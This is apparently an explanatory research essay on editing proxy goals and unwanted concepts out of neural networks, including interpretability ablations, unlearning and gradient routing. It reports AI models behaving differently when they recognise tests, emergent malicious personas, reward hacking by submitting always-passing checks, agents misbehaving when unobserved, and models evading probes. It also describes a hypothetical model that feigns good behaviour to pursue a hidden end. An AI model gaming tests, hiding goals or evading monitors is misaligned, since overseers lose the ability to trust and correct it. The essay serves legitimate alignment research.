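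Let c be 1 when the coin is to the agent's right and −1 when it is to the left, and suppose the agent's log-odds of moving right rather than left are

log-odds = 2 + c

In training the coin is always on the right, so the log-odds of moving right are 3 and the agent moves right 95% of the time. When the coin is on the left, the log-odds fall to 1 and the agent still moves right 73% of the time, because the constant 2 outweighs the agent's attraction to the coin, which contributes only 1. Removing the constant would repair the agent completely, because it would then move towards the coin 73% of the time on either side.

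None of the methods covered so far is likely to find that 2. LEACE uses the covariance between the activations and a label, which is zero for a constant, so it has nothing to fit. An SAE can store whatever all activations share in the constant vector b, which is not a feature, so SHIFT's annotators never see it. Replacing a component with its average does nothing if the component always equals its average. Attribution multiplies a slope by the change in activation between two inputs, which is zero for a constant. For the biographies, Marks and colleagues instead measured effects by setting features to zero, which could reveal a feature that is always on. It would still miss a constant in b or in the network's own *biases*, the fixed numbers that its layers add regardless of the input.

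The evidence on real agents is mixed. The CoinRun agent that kept moving to the right, through the end wall, behaved as if it had a fixed tendency to move right. But the critic's estimates peaked just before the wall, so some part of the network responded to it. In the maze, the attempt to weaken the agent's pull towards the corner failed. This could mean that the pull is a constant, but a badly chosen vector would explain the failure equally well. That agent also has to turn left or down to get around walls, so it can't simply have a preference for two moves. More plausibly, its destination is fixed in the weights while its route varies with the maze. If so, ablating the features that represent the route would also make the agent worse at reaching the cheese.

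Mirrored CoinRun levels, where the agent starts on the right and the level ends on the left, would be a simple first test. An agent that had learned to recognise the end of a level should run left, while one with a fixed tendency to run right should push against the right-hand wall. The researchers would have to check that mirroring didn't just confuse the agent, for instance by seeing whether it still dodged enemies.

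A more direct test would search for the best edit of each kind, using levels where the coin has been moved. One search could ablate any set of SAE features, and the other could change only the biases. If changing the biases turned the agent towards the coin without loss of skill, and no set of ablations did, that would be good evidence for a fixed tendency in that agent. A feature ablation that worked equally well would count against it. The test relies on the moved-coin levels as disambiguating data, so it would show where the goal is but not how to correct it when such data are missing.

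Comparing agents might also help, because a goal that is constant within one network can vary between networks. Researchers could train two agents from the same starting weights, one with the coin always on the right and the other with it always on the left, and then look for differences between them. The fifteen maze networks, with their different cheese regions, already allow this kind of comparison.

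### Wider edits and sparser networks

Concept scrubbing, which erases a concept at every layer, is a natural response when a network represents the concept redundantly. In SHIFT, ablating features in groups addresses the same problem. Both methods damage the network more than a single edit does, and neither can remove a goal that is a constant in the network rather than a feature.

Editing the weights can change a goal that is not a feature. In the toy agent, someone would only have to change the constant from 2 to 0. The weight edits by Hilton and colleagues and by Taufeeque and colleagues had fairly specific effects, but neither changed what the agent pursued. It is hard to know which number to change and by how much. If someone changed the 2 to −2, the toy agent would run left even when the coin was on its right. On the training levels, any reduction in the constant makes the agent slower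 to reach the coin, so someone with only those levels to go by would think the change was a mistake.

Gao and colleagues propose training networks that are easier to separate into parts. After each training step, they keep only the largest weights and set the rest to zero, until about one weight in a thousand is left in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons. For 20 simple tasks in Python code, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task with every other node fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that were equally good at predicting text. The one for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Deleting a circuit's few nodes severely damaged performance on its task,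 so the rest of the network didn't contain an adequate backup.

This could also help with fixed tendencies. The search for circuits would miss a constant, because replacing a constant with its average changes nothing. But Gao and colleagues also force most biases to zero, so a fixed preference could be stored in fewer places, and a person might be able to check the remaining biases individually.

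However, Gao and colleagues describe sparse networks as extremely inefficient to train and run, doubt that they will ever match the most capable models, and have not kept them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Interpreting each of the three circuits they studied took roughly a day of manual work. They have also trained sparse networks to imitate the internal activations of an ordinary one, so that people could study the sparse copy instead, but these results are preliminary. An edit that worked on the copy would still have to be carried over to the original. All their tasks involve choosing between two ways to continue a piece of code. A weight-sparse CoinRun agent would be a better test for goals, since its proxy is already known and the network could be small.

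## Does removal work when the model reasons about the concept strategically?

The biography classifier had no legitimate use for gender, so Marks and colleagues could delete every gender feature they found. An assistant needs a concept of what people approve of, because their approval is good evidence of what they want. If training has also taught it to seek approval for its own sake, erasing the concept could make it worse at its job. It would be better to remove only the motive to seek approval, if an edit can separate that from the knowledge of what people approve of.

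### Knowing about approval and acting for it

Suppose an assistant compares three answers. For each one, e is the evidence from the task itself that the answer is useful, and a is the user's predicted approval. Predicted approval is also evidence of usefulness, so the best estimate of usefulness is e + a. But the assistant has also learned to pursue approval itself, which adds another 2a, so it picks the answer with the highest e + 3a.

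| Answer | e | a | Original: e + 3a | Approval erased: e | Motive removed: e + a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 1 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Correct, and what the user asked | 3 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Correct, but not what the user asked | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The original assistant flatters the user. Erasing the approval feature stops this, but the assistant then answers the wrong question because it has lost its best clue to what the user wanted. Removing only the extra 2a gives the right answer.

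Whether that last edit is possible depends on how the network computes the sum. If one component estimates usefulness and another adds the 2a, someone could ablate the second. If the network calculates e + 3a in a single step, there is no separate motive to delete, and someone would have to know to lower the weight on a from 3 to 1. LEACE can't separate the two roles, because it removes a concept from an activation regardless of what later layers do with it. SHIFT could, but only if the network used different features for each role.

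### Stereotypes and recognition

In a case with a similar structure, Shan and Mueller (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether ablating SAE features could remove a language model's stereotypes without removing its ability to recognise demographic patterns. The model should be able to recognise that a first name is more common among one group of people, but it should not assign a race to engineers or janitors.

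They gave Gemma-2-9B lists of eight words and had it write a label after each one, such as one of four races. The words came from 400 first names or 41 professions. The names have correct labels, so recognition is a matter of accuracy. For professions, Shan and Mueller measured bias as

KL = Σ P(c) × log [P(c) / R(c)]

where P(c) is the share of the model's answers that put a profession in category c, and R(c) is a reference share, a quarter for each race. An even spread scores 0. Random answers would also score close to 0, so the accuracy on names is an important check that an ablation hasn't simply broken the model.

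They selected 100 features per layer, mainly in two ways. *Attribution* ranks features by their estimated effect on the model's answer, as SHIFT does. *Correlation* measures how closely a feature's activation tracks a demographic category, whether or not the model uses that feature for its answer. The table gives the results for race.

| Task used to select features | Selection method | Accuracy on names | Bias on professions |
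|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | – | 94.9% | 0.910 |
| Names | Attribution | 92.9% | 0.599 |
| Names | Correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 |
| Professions | Attribution | 94.3% | 0.700 |
| Professions | Correlation | 81.1% | 1.011 |

Attribution reduced the bias by up to 34% and lowered accuracy by two points. Correlation increased the bias and in one case also badly damaged recognition. Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotyping and recognition depend on separate mechanisms. The results suggest that the two are partly separable, which is encouraging for the problem of approval, but about two-thirds of the racial bias remained. That bias fell sharply for engineers and sheriffs but rose for janitors and carpenters.

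On gender, attribution slightly improved accuracy on names and reduced the bias on professions from 0.686 to 0.644. But that score is an average over 41 professions, and almost all of the reduction came from cooks, CEOs and supervisors, whose scores fell by 0.59, 0.54 and 0.54. For most other professions the model was as biased as before.

For education, the ranking of the two methods reversed. The model had to say what level of education each profession requires, and the reference shares came from US labour statistics. Ablating the features chosen by attribution increased the bias by 75.5%, because the model then answered "bachelor's degree" for almost every profession. It stopped assigning teachers a master's degree, which it had previously done a quarter of the time. Ablating the features chosen by correlation reduced the bias by 30.7%. A plausible reason is that the model must reason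 about education to answer at all, unlike race, so deleting the most influential features also deleted that reasoning. Removing an agent's concept of approval could easily damage its reasoning in the same way.

Other checks gave mixed results. Attribution ablations made the model's output about 30% less predictable to a second language model, a sign of messier text, though the most successful race ablation reduced predictability by only 3.4%. When Shan and Mueller reversed the format, so that the label came before the word, the race ablations lowered accuracy on names and increased the bias. If an edit had removed a motive, its effect should not depend on whether the label comes before or after the word.

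Removal worked better in a separate test of pronouns. In 240 sentences where the pronoun conflicts with the stereotype for an occupation, removing the features selected by attribution raised accuracy from 69.6% to 79.6%. The other selection methods raised it to between 78.3% and 78.9%, so this test gives little reason to prefer attribution. The test did not include removing a random set of features, which would have been a useful comparison.

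This would also be hard to do with a human judge. Shan and Mueller describe influential features that fire on dates, technical terms and programming code. They suggest that the model treats formal language as a sign of competence and associates competence with particular groups. Even if they are right, an annotator looking for features about race would have kept all of these.

### Suppressing the representation of being tested

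A language model's behaviour can also depend on how it interprets its situation. Anthropic has found that its Claude models often recognise when they are being tested. To check whether this is part of the reason they behave well, its researchers suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and measure how its behaviour changes.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the first model for which these results are available. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model showed awareness of being tested about 13% of the time, by challenging the testers or refusing to answer, and that it generally behaved unusually well afterwards. Features for "fake or suspicious content" and for AI safety grew stronger during training and were active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail.

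*Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how the researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. They steered the model along SAE features related to evaluations, and along vectors obtained by comparing prompts that described a scenario as fiction with prompts that described it as real. The model then mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. According to Transformer, it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so Anthropic attributes only part of its improvement to awareness of tests.

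Suppression had similar effects in later models. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that it modestly increased that model's cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set the model up, with limited effects on other measures. AISTR's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes the same pattern in Claude Mythos Preview. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported a slightly larger but still modest effect on deception and on leaving out important information.

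There are at least three explanations for these changes:

- The model behaves well in order to pass the test. Here it would be acting strategically, and suppression would show how it behaves when it has no test to pass.
- Recognising a test reminds the model of its principles. Anthropic thinks this more likely for Sonnet 4.5 and sees no sign of a wish to fool the testers.
- The model uses "this looks like a test" as a clue that somebody is trying to misuse it. Anthropic raises this possibility for Opus 4.6. Suppression would then remove an ability that the model also needs outside tests.

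The last of these is the approval problem again, since the same concept could support both a motive and a skill. thezvi says this shouldn't be hard to test. One way would be to collect real misuse attempts that the model doesn't take for tests and apply the same suppression. If the model became more cooperative on these too, the vectors would be affecting its ability to recognise misuse.

It is also unclear how much of the model's awareness of being tested the researchers removed. thezvi reports that steering Opus 4.6 reduced how often the model mentioned being tested but had little impact on awareness it did not mention, so complete suppression might have changed its behaviour more. Steering may also have changed too much, because it pushes activations by a fixed amount. This can take them past neutral towards "this is definitely real", or disturb unrelated concepts that share the direction.

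A good control would be a model whose behaviour outside tests is known, such as one of the models Hua and others trained to act differently when being evaluated. Researchers could then check whether suppression brings out that known behaviour or produces something new.

The issue has become more pressing with newer models. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, though the effects on behaviour have so far been modest. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, argues that Anthropic underestimates that model's awareness of tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude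 model, and Anthropic says that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. Training can also change how a model represents whatever its developers monitor, so they have to recheck the vectors for each model.

These edits are useful for diagnosing a model's behavior. None was meant to improve that behavior, and where they changed it, they mostly made it worse. If a model behaves well only when it represents a situation as a test, removing that representation exposes how it behaves otherwise, and that behavior still needs to be corrected.

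### Suppressing a persona

*Emergent misalignment* provides a better example of suppression as a repair. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got the same result with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

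This resembles learning from ambiguous data, because thousands of examples of bad car advice fit both the rule "give bad advice about cars" and the rule "be a malicious character". The text a language model is first trained on contains many such characters, so the second rule may be easy to learn. It sometimes appeared explicitly in the reasoning of reasoning models. For example, after reinforcement learning that rewarded insecure code, the reasoning of one version of OpenAI's o3-mini included a "bad boy" persona.

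To find what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on its base model. They applied the SAE to the model before and after fine-tuning, using 44 questions that tend to bring out the misbehaviour, and took the 1,000 features whose average activation rose most. They then steered the model with each feature and kept the ten that controlled the misbehaviour most strongly.

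The strongest of the ten features, called the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to make a chatbot play a character without rules. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model malicious, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misbehaviour. The other nine features could also be used to cause or suppress misbehaviour. Several of these relate to sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice.

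The two-way test is good evidence that the feature affects behaviour, but subtracting a direction is different from ablating a feature. Suppose the toxic-persona feature is at 3 on one word and at 0 on the next. Ablation would set both to 0. Subtracting 5 from the feature's value on every word gives −2 and −5, which the SAE never produces. The experiment therefore shows that pushing the model away from the persona suppresses the misbehaviour, but not whether deleting the persona would be enough.

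The push also made some answers incoherent. Wang and colleagues increased its strength until this affected up to 10% of answers, and reported the results at that limit. A developer would be unlikely to accept that many incoherent answers.

Each fine-tuned model had its own mixture of bad behaviours, and no single feature reproduced any of those mixtures. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic-persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, whereas steering with one of the sarcasm features did make it less accurate. Deleting only the strongest feature might therefore leave a model that no longer suggests crimes but still gives wrong medical advice.

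*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) repeated the approach on four openly available models. Steering single features made well-behaved models misbehave in up to 62% of answers, and returned misaligned models to nearly their original rate of misbehavior. Fine-tuning had also weakened features related to safety and the model's identity as an assistant, so a full repair might have to restore some features as well as suppress others.

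Ordinary retraining corrected the misbehaviour more easily. Wang and colleagues retrained their insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code, and its misbehaviour fell to 0.1%. Retraining it on correct health advice for the same number of steps reduced the misbehaviour to 0.5%, although the toxic-persona feature stayed somewhat above its original level.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy. They already knew about the misbehaviour, could provoke it with a fixed list of questions, and had copies of the model from before and after a short, narrow round of training. Researchers would have none of these advantages with a proxy goal that a model acquired over a long and varied training run.

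### An end that stays inactive in training

The persona was also visible in what the model said. A harder case is a model that behaves well in training only as a means to some other end. It might do good work to stay in use so that it can pursue that end later. There would be no bad behaviour to trace back to a feature. This case is hypothetical, and no experiment described here has produced such a model.

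Let E be the activation of a feature that represents the end. Whether SHIFT would find it from the training data depends on how the model uses it. Three versions of the model show the range:

| How the model decides | Log-odds of good work | E in training | Increase in loss when E is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It plans every time | 8E | 1 | 0.69 |
| It plans, but good work is also a habit | 8 + 8E | 1 | 0.0003 |
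| Good work is a habit until an opportunity arises | 8 − 20E | 0 | 0 |

The first model does good work only to reach its goal, so deleting the goal has a large effect, well above SHIFT's threshold of 0.1. But the model would then have no reason to do good work, and would have to learn to pursue the task itself.

In the second case, the habit alone makes good work almost certain, so the loss barely changes. Measuring log-odds instead would reveal the goal, because they would fall from 16 to 8.

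The third model is the most worrying. Its end is inactive on every training example, so its effect there is exactly zero by any measure. When a real opportunity arises, E rises to 1, the log-odds fall to −12, and the model stops doing good work. Further training on the same data wouldn't remove the end either, because the size of a weight's update depends on the activation the weight multiplies, which is zero here.

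### Does planning have to use the end?

The natural reply is that if a model chooses to do good work because the work serves a goal, the model must represent that goal, or something derived from it, when it makes the choice. If the goal plays no part in training, it doesn't explain the good behaviour there, and there is no obvious reason why the model would have acquired it.

This is a strong reply to the claim that a model could be scheming in every training example and leave no trace. It is weaker against the third model in the table, which might have planned early in training and then formed a habit as the same plan kept succeeding. The planning might also be rare. If the model worked out the consequences in only one example in a hundred, and the goal had an effect of 0.69 each time, the average effect would be about 0.007, far below SHIFT's threshold. Ranking features by their largest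 effect on any example would catch this case but add many irrelevant features to the annotator's list.

Some evidence supports the reply. The Sokoban agents extended their plans backwards from the target squares, so their goal was active while they planned. Sonnet 4.5's representation of being tested influenced its behaviour even when the model did not mention being tested, which suggests that a consideration can be detected inside a model without appearing in its answers.

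The persona experiments are more relevant to this question. Wang and colleagues checked whether they could have found the persona features using only the training examples, without the questions designed to provoke misbehaviour. They ranked features by how much their activation on those examples had risen during fine-tuning. The toxic persona feature ranked 58th out of 2.1 million, and the three main sarcasm features were also in the top 100, so an annotator could have found them. But two of the ten features that controlled the misbehaviour were not in the top 1,000.

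They also mixed bad examples into good ones. When only 5% of the examples were bad, the toxic-persona feature was noticeably more active, although the model still scored 0% for misbehaviour. Monitoring a feature can therefore reveal a problem before a behavioural test does.

But steering GPT-4o towards the persona made the bad advice in the training data easier to predict, so training directly favored strengthening it. A model that does good work as a means to an end produces training data with no bad advice in it. The experiments show that a persona is visible in training when it is useful there, but they don't provide evidence about the third model in the table. Audits of models with planted objectives don't settle this either, because the models' designers deliberately trained those objectives in.

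The choice of SAE also matters, because an SAE learns only features that are active in its training data. Wang and colleagues could use one trained before the fine-tuning because the personas already existed in the original model. If a goal first appeared in later training and was inactive on all the available text, the SAE would have no feature for it.

If the feature did exist, researchers might still find it without seeing it active. In the third model, its activation is zero, but the log-odds would still change by 20 for each unit of E, so a search for inactive features with steep slopes on the log-odds could list it as a candidate. With millions of features in the dictionary, that list could be very long, and the annotator would have no training examples to show what any of the listed features represented.

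## Does the network relearn what was removed?

Developers often keep training a model after they have repaired it. They fine-tune language models for new uses, and some agents go on learning from rewards. If the new data are as ambiguous as the old, the proxy goal still earns full reward on every example, so nothing in the training signal discourages the use of any trace that survived the edit. What the training signal does encourage depends on the procedure:

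- *Ablate and stop.* With no further training, the model can't relearn anything, but nothing repairs the damage either. The edits to the maze agent and the CoinRun agent were of this kind.
- *Train under ablation.* The ablation stays on while some or all of the model trains. The training signal rewards any other way of getting the right answers, including a new encoding of the proxy if the trainable parts can build one. Retraining SHIFT's classifier was a mild case, because only the classification head could change.
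- *Edit and train freely.* Someone changes the weights once, after which every weight can move again. The training signal rewards the deleted pathway as much as it did before.

### How a trace grows

A surviving trace doesn't have to take over again. Suppose a linear classifier receives the intended signal y at strength 1 and a trace of the spurious signal z at strength s. Both signals are 1 or −1, and they agree on every training example:

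log-odds = w₁y + w₂sz

If both weights start at zero, each training step changes w₂ by s times as much as w₁, so w₂ always equals s × w₁. The trace then contributes s²w₁ to the log-odds, while the intended signal contributes w₁. At s = 0.1, the trace contributes only 1% as much. At s = 2, it contributes four times as much, and the classifier is wrong whenever the two signals disagree. A linear classifier will therefore make little use of a weak trace, even though using it causes no errors on the training data.

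A deeper network can also strengthen the trace itself. Suppose an early layer writes the proxy z with weight u and a later layer reads it with weight v, adding uvz to the log-odds. Each training step changes each weight in proportion to the other. If an edit sets v to zero but leaves u at 2, v starts growing again immediately. Setting both to zero stops either from changing, so the network can't relearn the proxy through this path.

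*Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) describes a deletion of the second kind. The method ties a concept to a chosen dimension during training, then zeroes the weights that write to that dimension and those that read from it. According to the paper, the concept has probably left a lasting imprint on the other dimensions. If so, further training wouldn't have to build a new path from nothing.

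### Two retrained classifiers

Retraining SHIFT's classifier did not restore its reliance on gender, but refitting a classifier after LEACE restored much of the gap between women and men. Both experiments kept the language model fixed and changed only a linear classifier, so neither result shows a network rebuilding a concept. No experiment has explained the difference, and the explanation that follows is inference.

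The choice of measure probably doesn't explain the difference. With four equal groups, a gender accuracy of 52% means the classifier predicts "nurse" about 4 percentage points more often for women than for men, averaged over the two professions. The gap after refitting on LEACE's output was 0.158, or about 16 points. The two figures are averaged differently, but that is unlikely to account for a difference this large.

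The position of the edit may matter more. SHIFT removed features at many points in the network, starting with the word embeddings, so later layers had less gender information to combine with profession. LEACE edited only BERT's last layer, after any such combining. For example, a coordinate could be 1 for female nurses, −1 for an equal number of female surgeons and 0 for all men. Its average is zero for both women and men, so LEACE doesn't need to change it. A refitted classifier can use it to tell nurses from surgeons, but only among women, which makes the classifier more accurate for women than for men.

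The tasks also differ in difficulty. SHIFT's retrained classifiers only had to separate professors from nurses, and they made few errors that leftover gender information could correct. The classifier refitted after LEACE had to choose among 28 professions and made many more errors, so leftover gender information could improve its accuracy more. Applying both methods to the same biographies, with the same layer and number of professions, would distinguish between these explanations.

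### Concepts that came back

Deleted concepts can return quickly when researchers also train the rest of the network. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) fine-tuned small language models to recognise names of people, places and organisations. They ranked the neurons by how much each one's response to place names differed from its response to other concepts, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the models on the same task.

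In DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, the deletion lowered the F1 score for name recognition (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) from 0.937 to 0.034. The score rose to 0.915 after two passes through the training data and to 0.928 after eight. The concept had moved to earlier layers, into neurons that had often responded to similar concepts before. These neurons now represented a mixture of their original concept and the relearned one.

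This is close to a worst case for removal, because the retraining task required the model to recognise places. A model with a proxy goal could usually learn the intended goal instead, since it would earn the same reward. The recovery is also less remarkable than it sounds, because the original fine-tuning had taken only three passes. Retraining can also repair random damage. When Lo and colleagues removed the same number of neurons at random from another model, DistilGPT2, its score fell from 0.443 to 0.219, a larger drop than targeted deletion had caused. The score recovered more slowly than after targeted deletion, but slightly exceeded its original value after eight passes.

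When a model regains deleted knowledge after being retrained on it, the model may have recovered something it still had or learned it again from scratch. To tell these apart, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, made a language model "unlearn" a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of historical events, then retrained it on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Because knowing some of the facts doesn't help in guessing the others, correct answers on the last fifth must come from information still in the weights.

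"Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?" tests three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. One trains the model to do worse on the unwanted facts, another trains it on wrong answers, and the third, called RMU, scrambles its activations on unwanted topics. After unlearning, the model was retrained on some of the unwanted facts and tested on the others. With every method, its accuracy on facts learned in pretraining was at least 88% of that of a model that had the same retraining but no unlearning, so most of the information had been hidden rather than removed.

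The results were different for made-up birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. RMU still left most of them recoverable, but the other two methods brought the ratio below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2% on the test by guessing, so those two methods may have removed nearly all of the model's knowledge of them. A proxy goal learned in a short final stage of training might therefore be easier to remove than one learned during pretraining. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on one dataset of facts, and Deeb and Roger did not test goals.

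Their main result is that training on some of the hidden facts revived others that were not in the training data. Similarly, after a model with a proxy goal is repaired, further training on ambiguous cases might revive the hidden proxy, which would then also govern the model's behavior in cases where it conflicts with the intended goal.

Newer methods resist relearning better, at least in the tests their developers report. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) removed knowledge about biological weapons from a 7-billion-parameter model, then retrained the model on some of the same material. After three passes, the unlearning score fell from 0.74 to 0.49 with NPO, an established method, but stayed at 0.74 with the paper's addition to NPO. When the retraining used 60 examples, the score was 0.37 with NPO alone and 0.64 with the addition. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning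 Attacks* (2026) used Deeb and Roger's test to compare models that had initially forgotten the same amount. Retraining recovered less knowledge when the paper's method had been used.

Other recent results are less encouraging. The method introduced in *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.97 out of 1 in one comparison, ahead of 0.83 for the runner-up, but a single pass of training on the forgotten data degraded both. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a modest amount of relearning raised accuracy on biology and cybersecurity questions by 27 percentage points after RMU and by 30 after a variant of it. Some models that seemed to resist relearning had collapsed and could no longer do much of anything.

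A method can also look robust because nobody has tried the right retraining. When Deeb and Roger tested a technique designed to resist fine-tuning, they searched a wide range of learning rates and training lengths and recovered as much accuracy as they got from fine-tuning the original model. Ordinary developers would not search so hard for a way to revive a proxy, but they could revive it unintentionally, because training on ambiguous data rewards it.

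### Training with the concept switched off

It may be easier to prevent a model from learning a proxy than to remove one later. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for preventing this learning. The method uses interpretability tools to find directions that represent unwanted concepts, then projects them out of the activations while the model is fine-tuned on unchanged data. On emergent misalignment, one of three tasks tested, it reduced misaligned answers about tenfold without making the model worse at what it was trained to do.

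Like SHIFT, this method depends mainly on someone being able to recognise the unwanted directions. It also starts from a model that has not yet learned to act on the concept during the fine-tuning in question, whereas an agent that already pursues a proxy would have to unlearn it.

Training under ablation raises the question that Belrose and colleagues left open in *LEACE*: would the network learn to encode the erased concept nonlinearly? If the eraser stays fixed while the layers before it train, the network has an easier option. When the activations average zero, LEACE's formula for a binary concept becomes r(x) = x − c(a · x), where c is the direction it removes and a the one it measures along, scaled so that a · c = 1. Suppose training teaches an earlier layer to add the concept along some new direction u. The eraser then outputs

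r(x + uz) = r(x) + z × [u − c(a · u)]

The last term vanishes only if u is parallel to c. BERT has 768 dimensions, and the concept would survive the eraser along almost any other direction, where a linear probe could read it. Refitting the eraser after every training step would prevent this, and only then would the network need a nonlinear code or a path around the edited layer.

Nobody seems to have run this experiment with LEACE. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) provides the nearest evidence. It fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on toxic comments and added a penalty whenever a linear probe detected toxicity in the model's activations. The model could reduce the penalty by becoming less toxic or by representing toxicity in a way the probe would miss.

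The network showed a slight sign of evading the probes used for the penalty. After training, these probes ranked a toxic response above a harmless one 94–96% of the time, compared with 97% after training without a penalty. But newly trained probes still did so 96–97% of the time, so toxicity remained easy to read linearly. The penalty also barely worked, as the share of toxic responses rose from 22% to 35% with it and to 38% without it.

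Wehner and Fritz had more success with preference training, which used the probe only to choose which of the model's own responses to favour. Toxic responses fell from 23% to about 15%, and new probes detected toxicity in 93–99% of comparisons. One likely reason is that this method gives the model no direct gradient for fooling the probe. The results are noisy and come from a single run of each method. A penalty based on one probe also puts much less pressure on the model than an eraser that blocks every linear predictor. Wehner and Fritz also cite Gupta and Jenner (2025), who found that language models can learn to evade ordinary linear probes during reinforcement learning, though some other types of probe resisted this. The answer to Belrose and colleagues' question may therefore depend on how the concept is suppressed and how much the model gains by keeping it.

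### Deciding in advance where a goal is stored

Researchers can try to control where a network learns a proxy, instead of searching for it after training. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this by changing the backward pass, which computes how each weight should change. Every example still passes forward through the whole network. During the backward pass, a mask multiplies the gradient by 1 in the parts of the network that should learn from that example and by 0 in the parts that should not. After training, the researchers delete the part that learned from the unwanted examples.

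Their reinforcement-learning experiment is one of the few in which deletion removed a goal from an agent that could already pursue it. The agent moves around a 5×5 grid that contains a diamond and a ghost, and an episode ends when it reaches either one. The designers want it to reach the diamond, but they can see which object it reached only in some episodes, because each square is under oversight with a certain probability. The agent can see which squares are under oversight, so it can behave differently when nobody is checking.

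Ordinary training gave −1 for reaching a ghost under oversight and +1 for reaching anything else. The agent learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to seek nearby ghosts otherwise. This behaviour fits the rewards perfectly, because an unobserved ghost earned as much as a diamond and a nearby ghost took less time to reach.

For the routed agent, Cloud and colleagues built a network with two "experts", one for diamonds and one for ghosts, and a gate that sets the weight of each. When the agent reached a diamond or a ghost under oversight, only the expert for that object learned from the episode. All other episodes trained the whole network normally. After training, the researchers used only the diamond expert.

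This agent did about as well with 5% oversight as the alternatives did with 30%. Even with 1%, it learned something useful. The labelled episodes seem to have given each expert a role, and the unlabelled episodes then mostly strengthened whichever expert was already responsible. Cloud and colleagues call this *absorption*.

Here the deletion removed ghost-seeking and left diamond-seeking intact, which no edit to the maze agent achieved. But Cloud and colleagues knew about both goals before training and had labelled examples of each. In CoinRun, every training episode ends at both the coin and the wall, so no episode could be labelled as an example of only one goal. The method also requires the rest of the network to behave sensibly on its own, and Cloud and colleagues warn that it will not always do so. They did not train the agent further after deleting the ghost expert.

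*Gradient Routing* tested relearning in a small language model trained on children's stories. It routed the training updates from stories that mention forests or trees into extra neurons, then deleted those neurons. It then retrained the model on 64 such stories to see how much of its ability to predict them returned. When all the forest stories were labelled, leaving them out of training made the model most resistant to relearning. When only some were labelled, routing did better, because a model trained without the labelled stories still learned about forests from the unlabelled ones.

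In a larger model, with 700 million parameters, 20 words related to viruses and genetics were routed to a chosen region. Deleting that region raised the model's loss by 1.69 on biology texts and by even more, 1.94, on general text. After a short repair on general text and 20 steps of training on two biology documents, the loss was still 0.18 higher on biology texts and 0.03 higher on general text. The deletion therefore did some lasting damage specific to biological knowledge, though much less than the initial damage.

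### Routing reward hacks

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies a newer version of the method to reward hacking in language models. The researchers add two sets of new neurons to an existing model, one to keep and one to delete. A monitor reads the model's attempts and flags some of the hacks. Training on a flagged attempt changes only the neurons that will be deleted, while training on an unflagged attempt changes both sets. The researchers also train the model without the neurons marked for deletion, on a separate task where hacking is impossible, so that it keeps working once they are removed.

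They tried this on Qwen3-8B with an arithmetic game in which the model must submit both a solution and the code that checks it. The model can cheat by submitting a check that always passes, by removing the rule that each number may appear only once, or by solving an easier problem. The monitor caught only the checks that always pass.

| Training method | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| No intervention | Submits checks that always pass in most attempts |
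| Penalty for flagged hacks | Stops doing that, but removes the rule in about 26% of attempts |
| Both sets of neurons learn from everything, then one set deleted | Hacks in about 22% of attempts |
| Routing, before deletion | Submits checks that always pass in up to 38% of attempts |
| Routing, after deletion | Almost no hacks of any kind |

The penalty produced the most dangerous result, because the monitor would have flagged no cheating. With routing, the model had no incentive to avoid the monitor, because being flagged did not lower its reward. It learned only the hack that the monitor could detect, and deleting the marked neurons removed that hack. On a version of the game where cheating is impossible, its solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before this training.

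Ward and colleagues suggest that the model had little to gain from discovering another hack because it already had the detectable one. That can't be the whole explanation, because routing also worked in some smaller tests where the model used undetected hacks throughout training. Perhaps the neurons marked for deletion already made such hacks likely, so each hack changed the rest of the network less. The researchers have only limited evidence for this, and weak evidence that absorption contributed.

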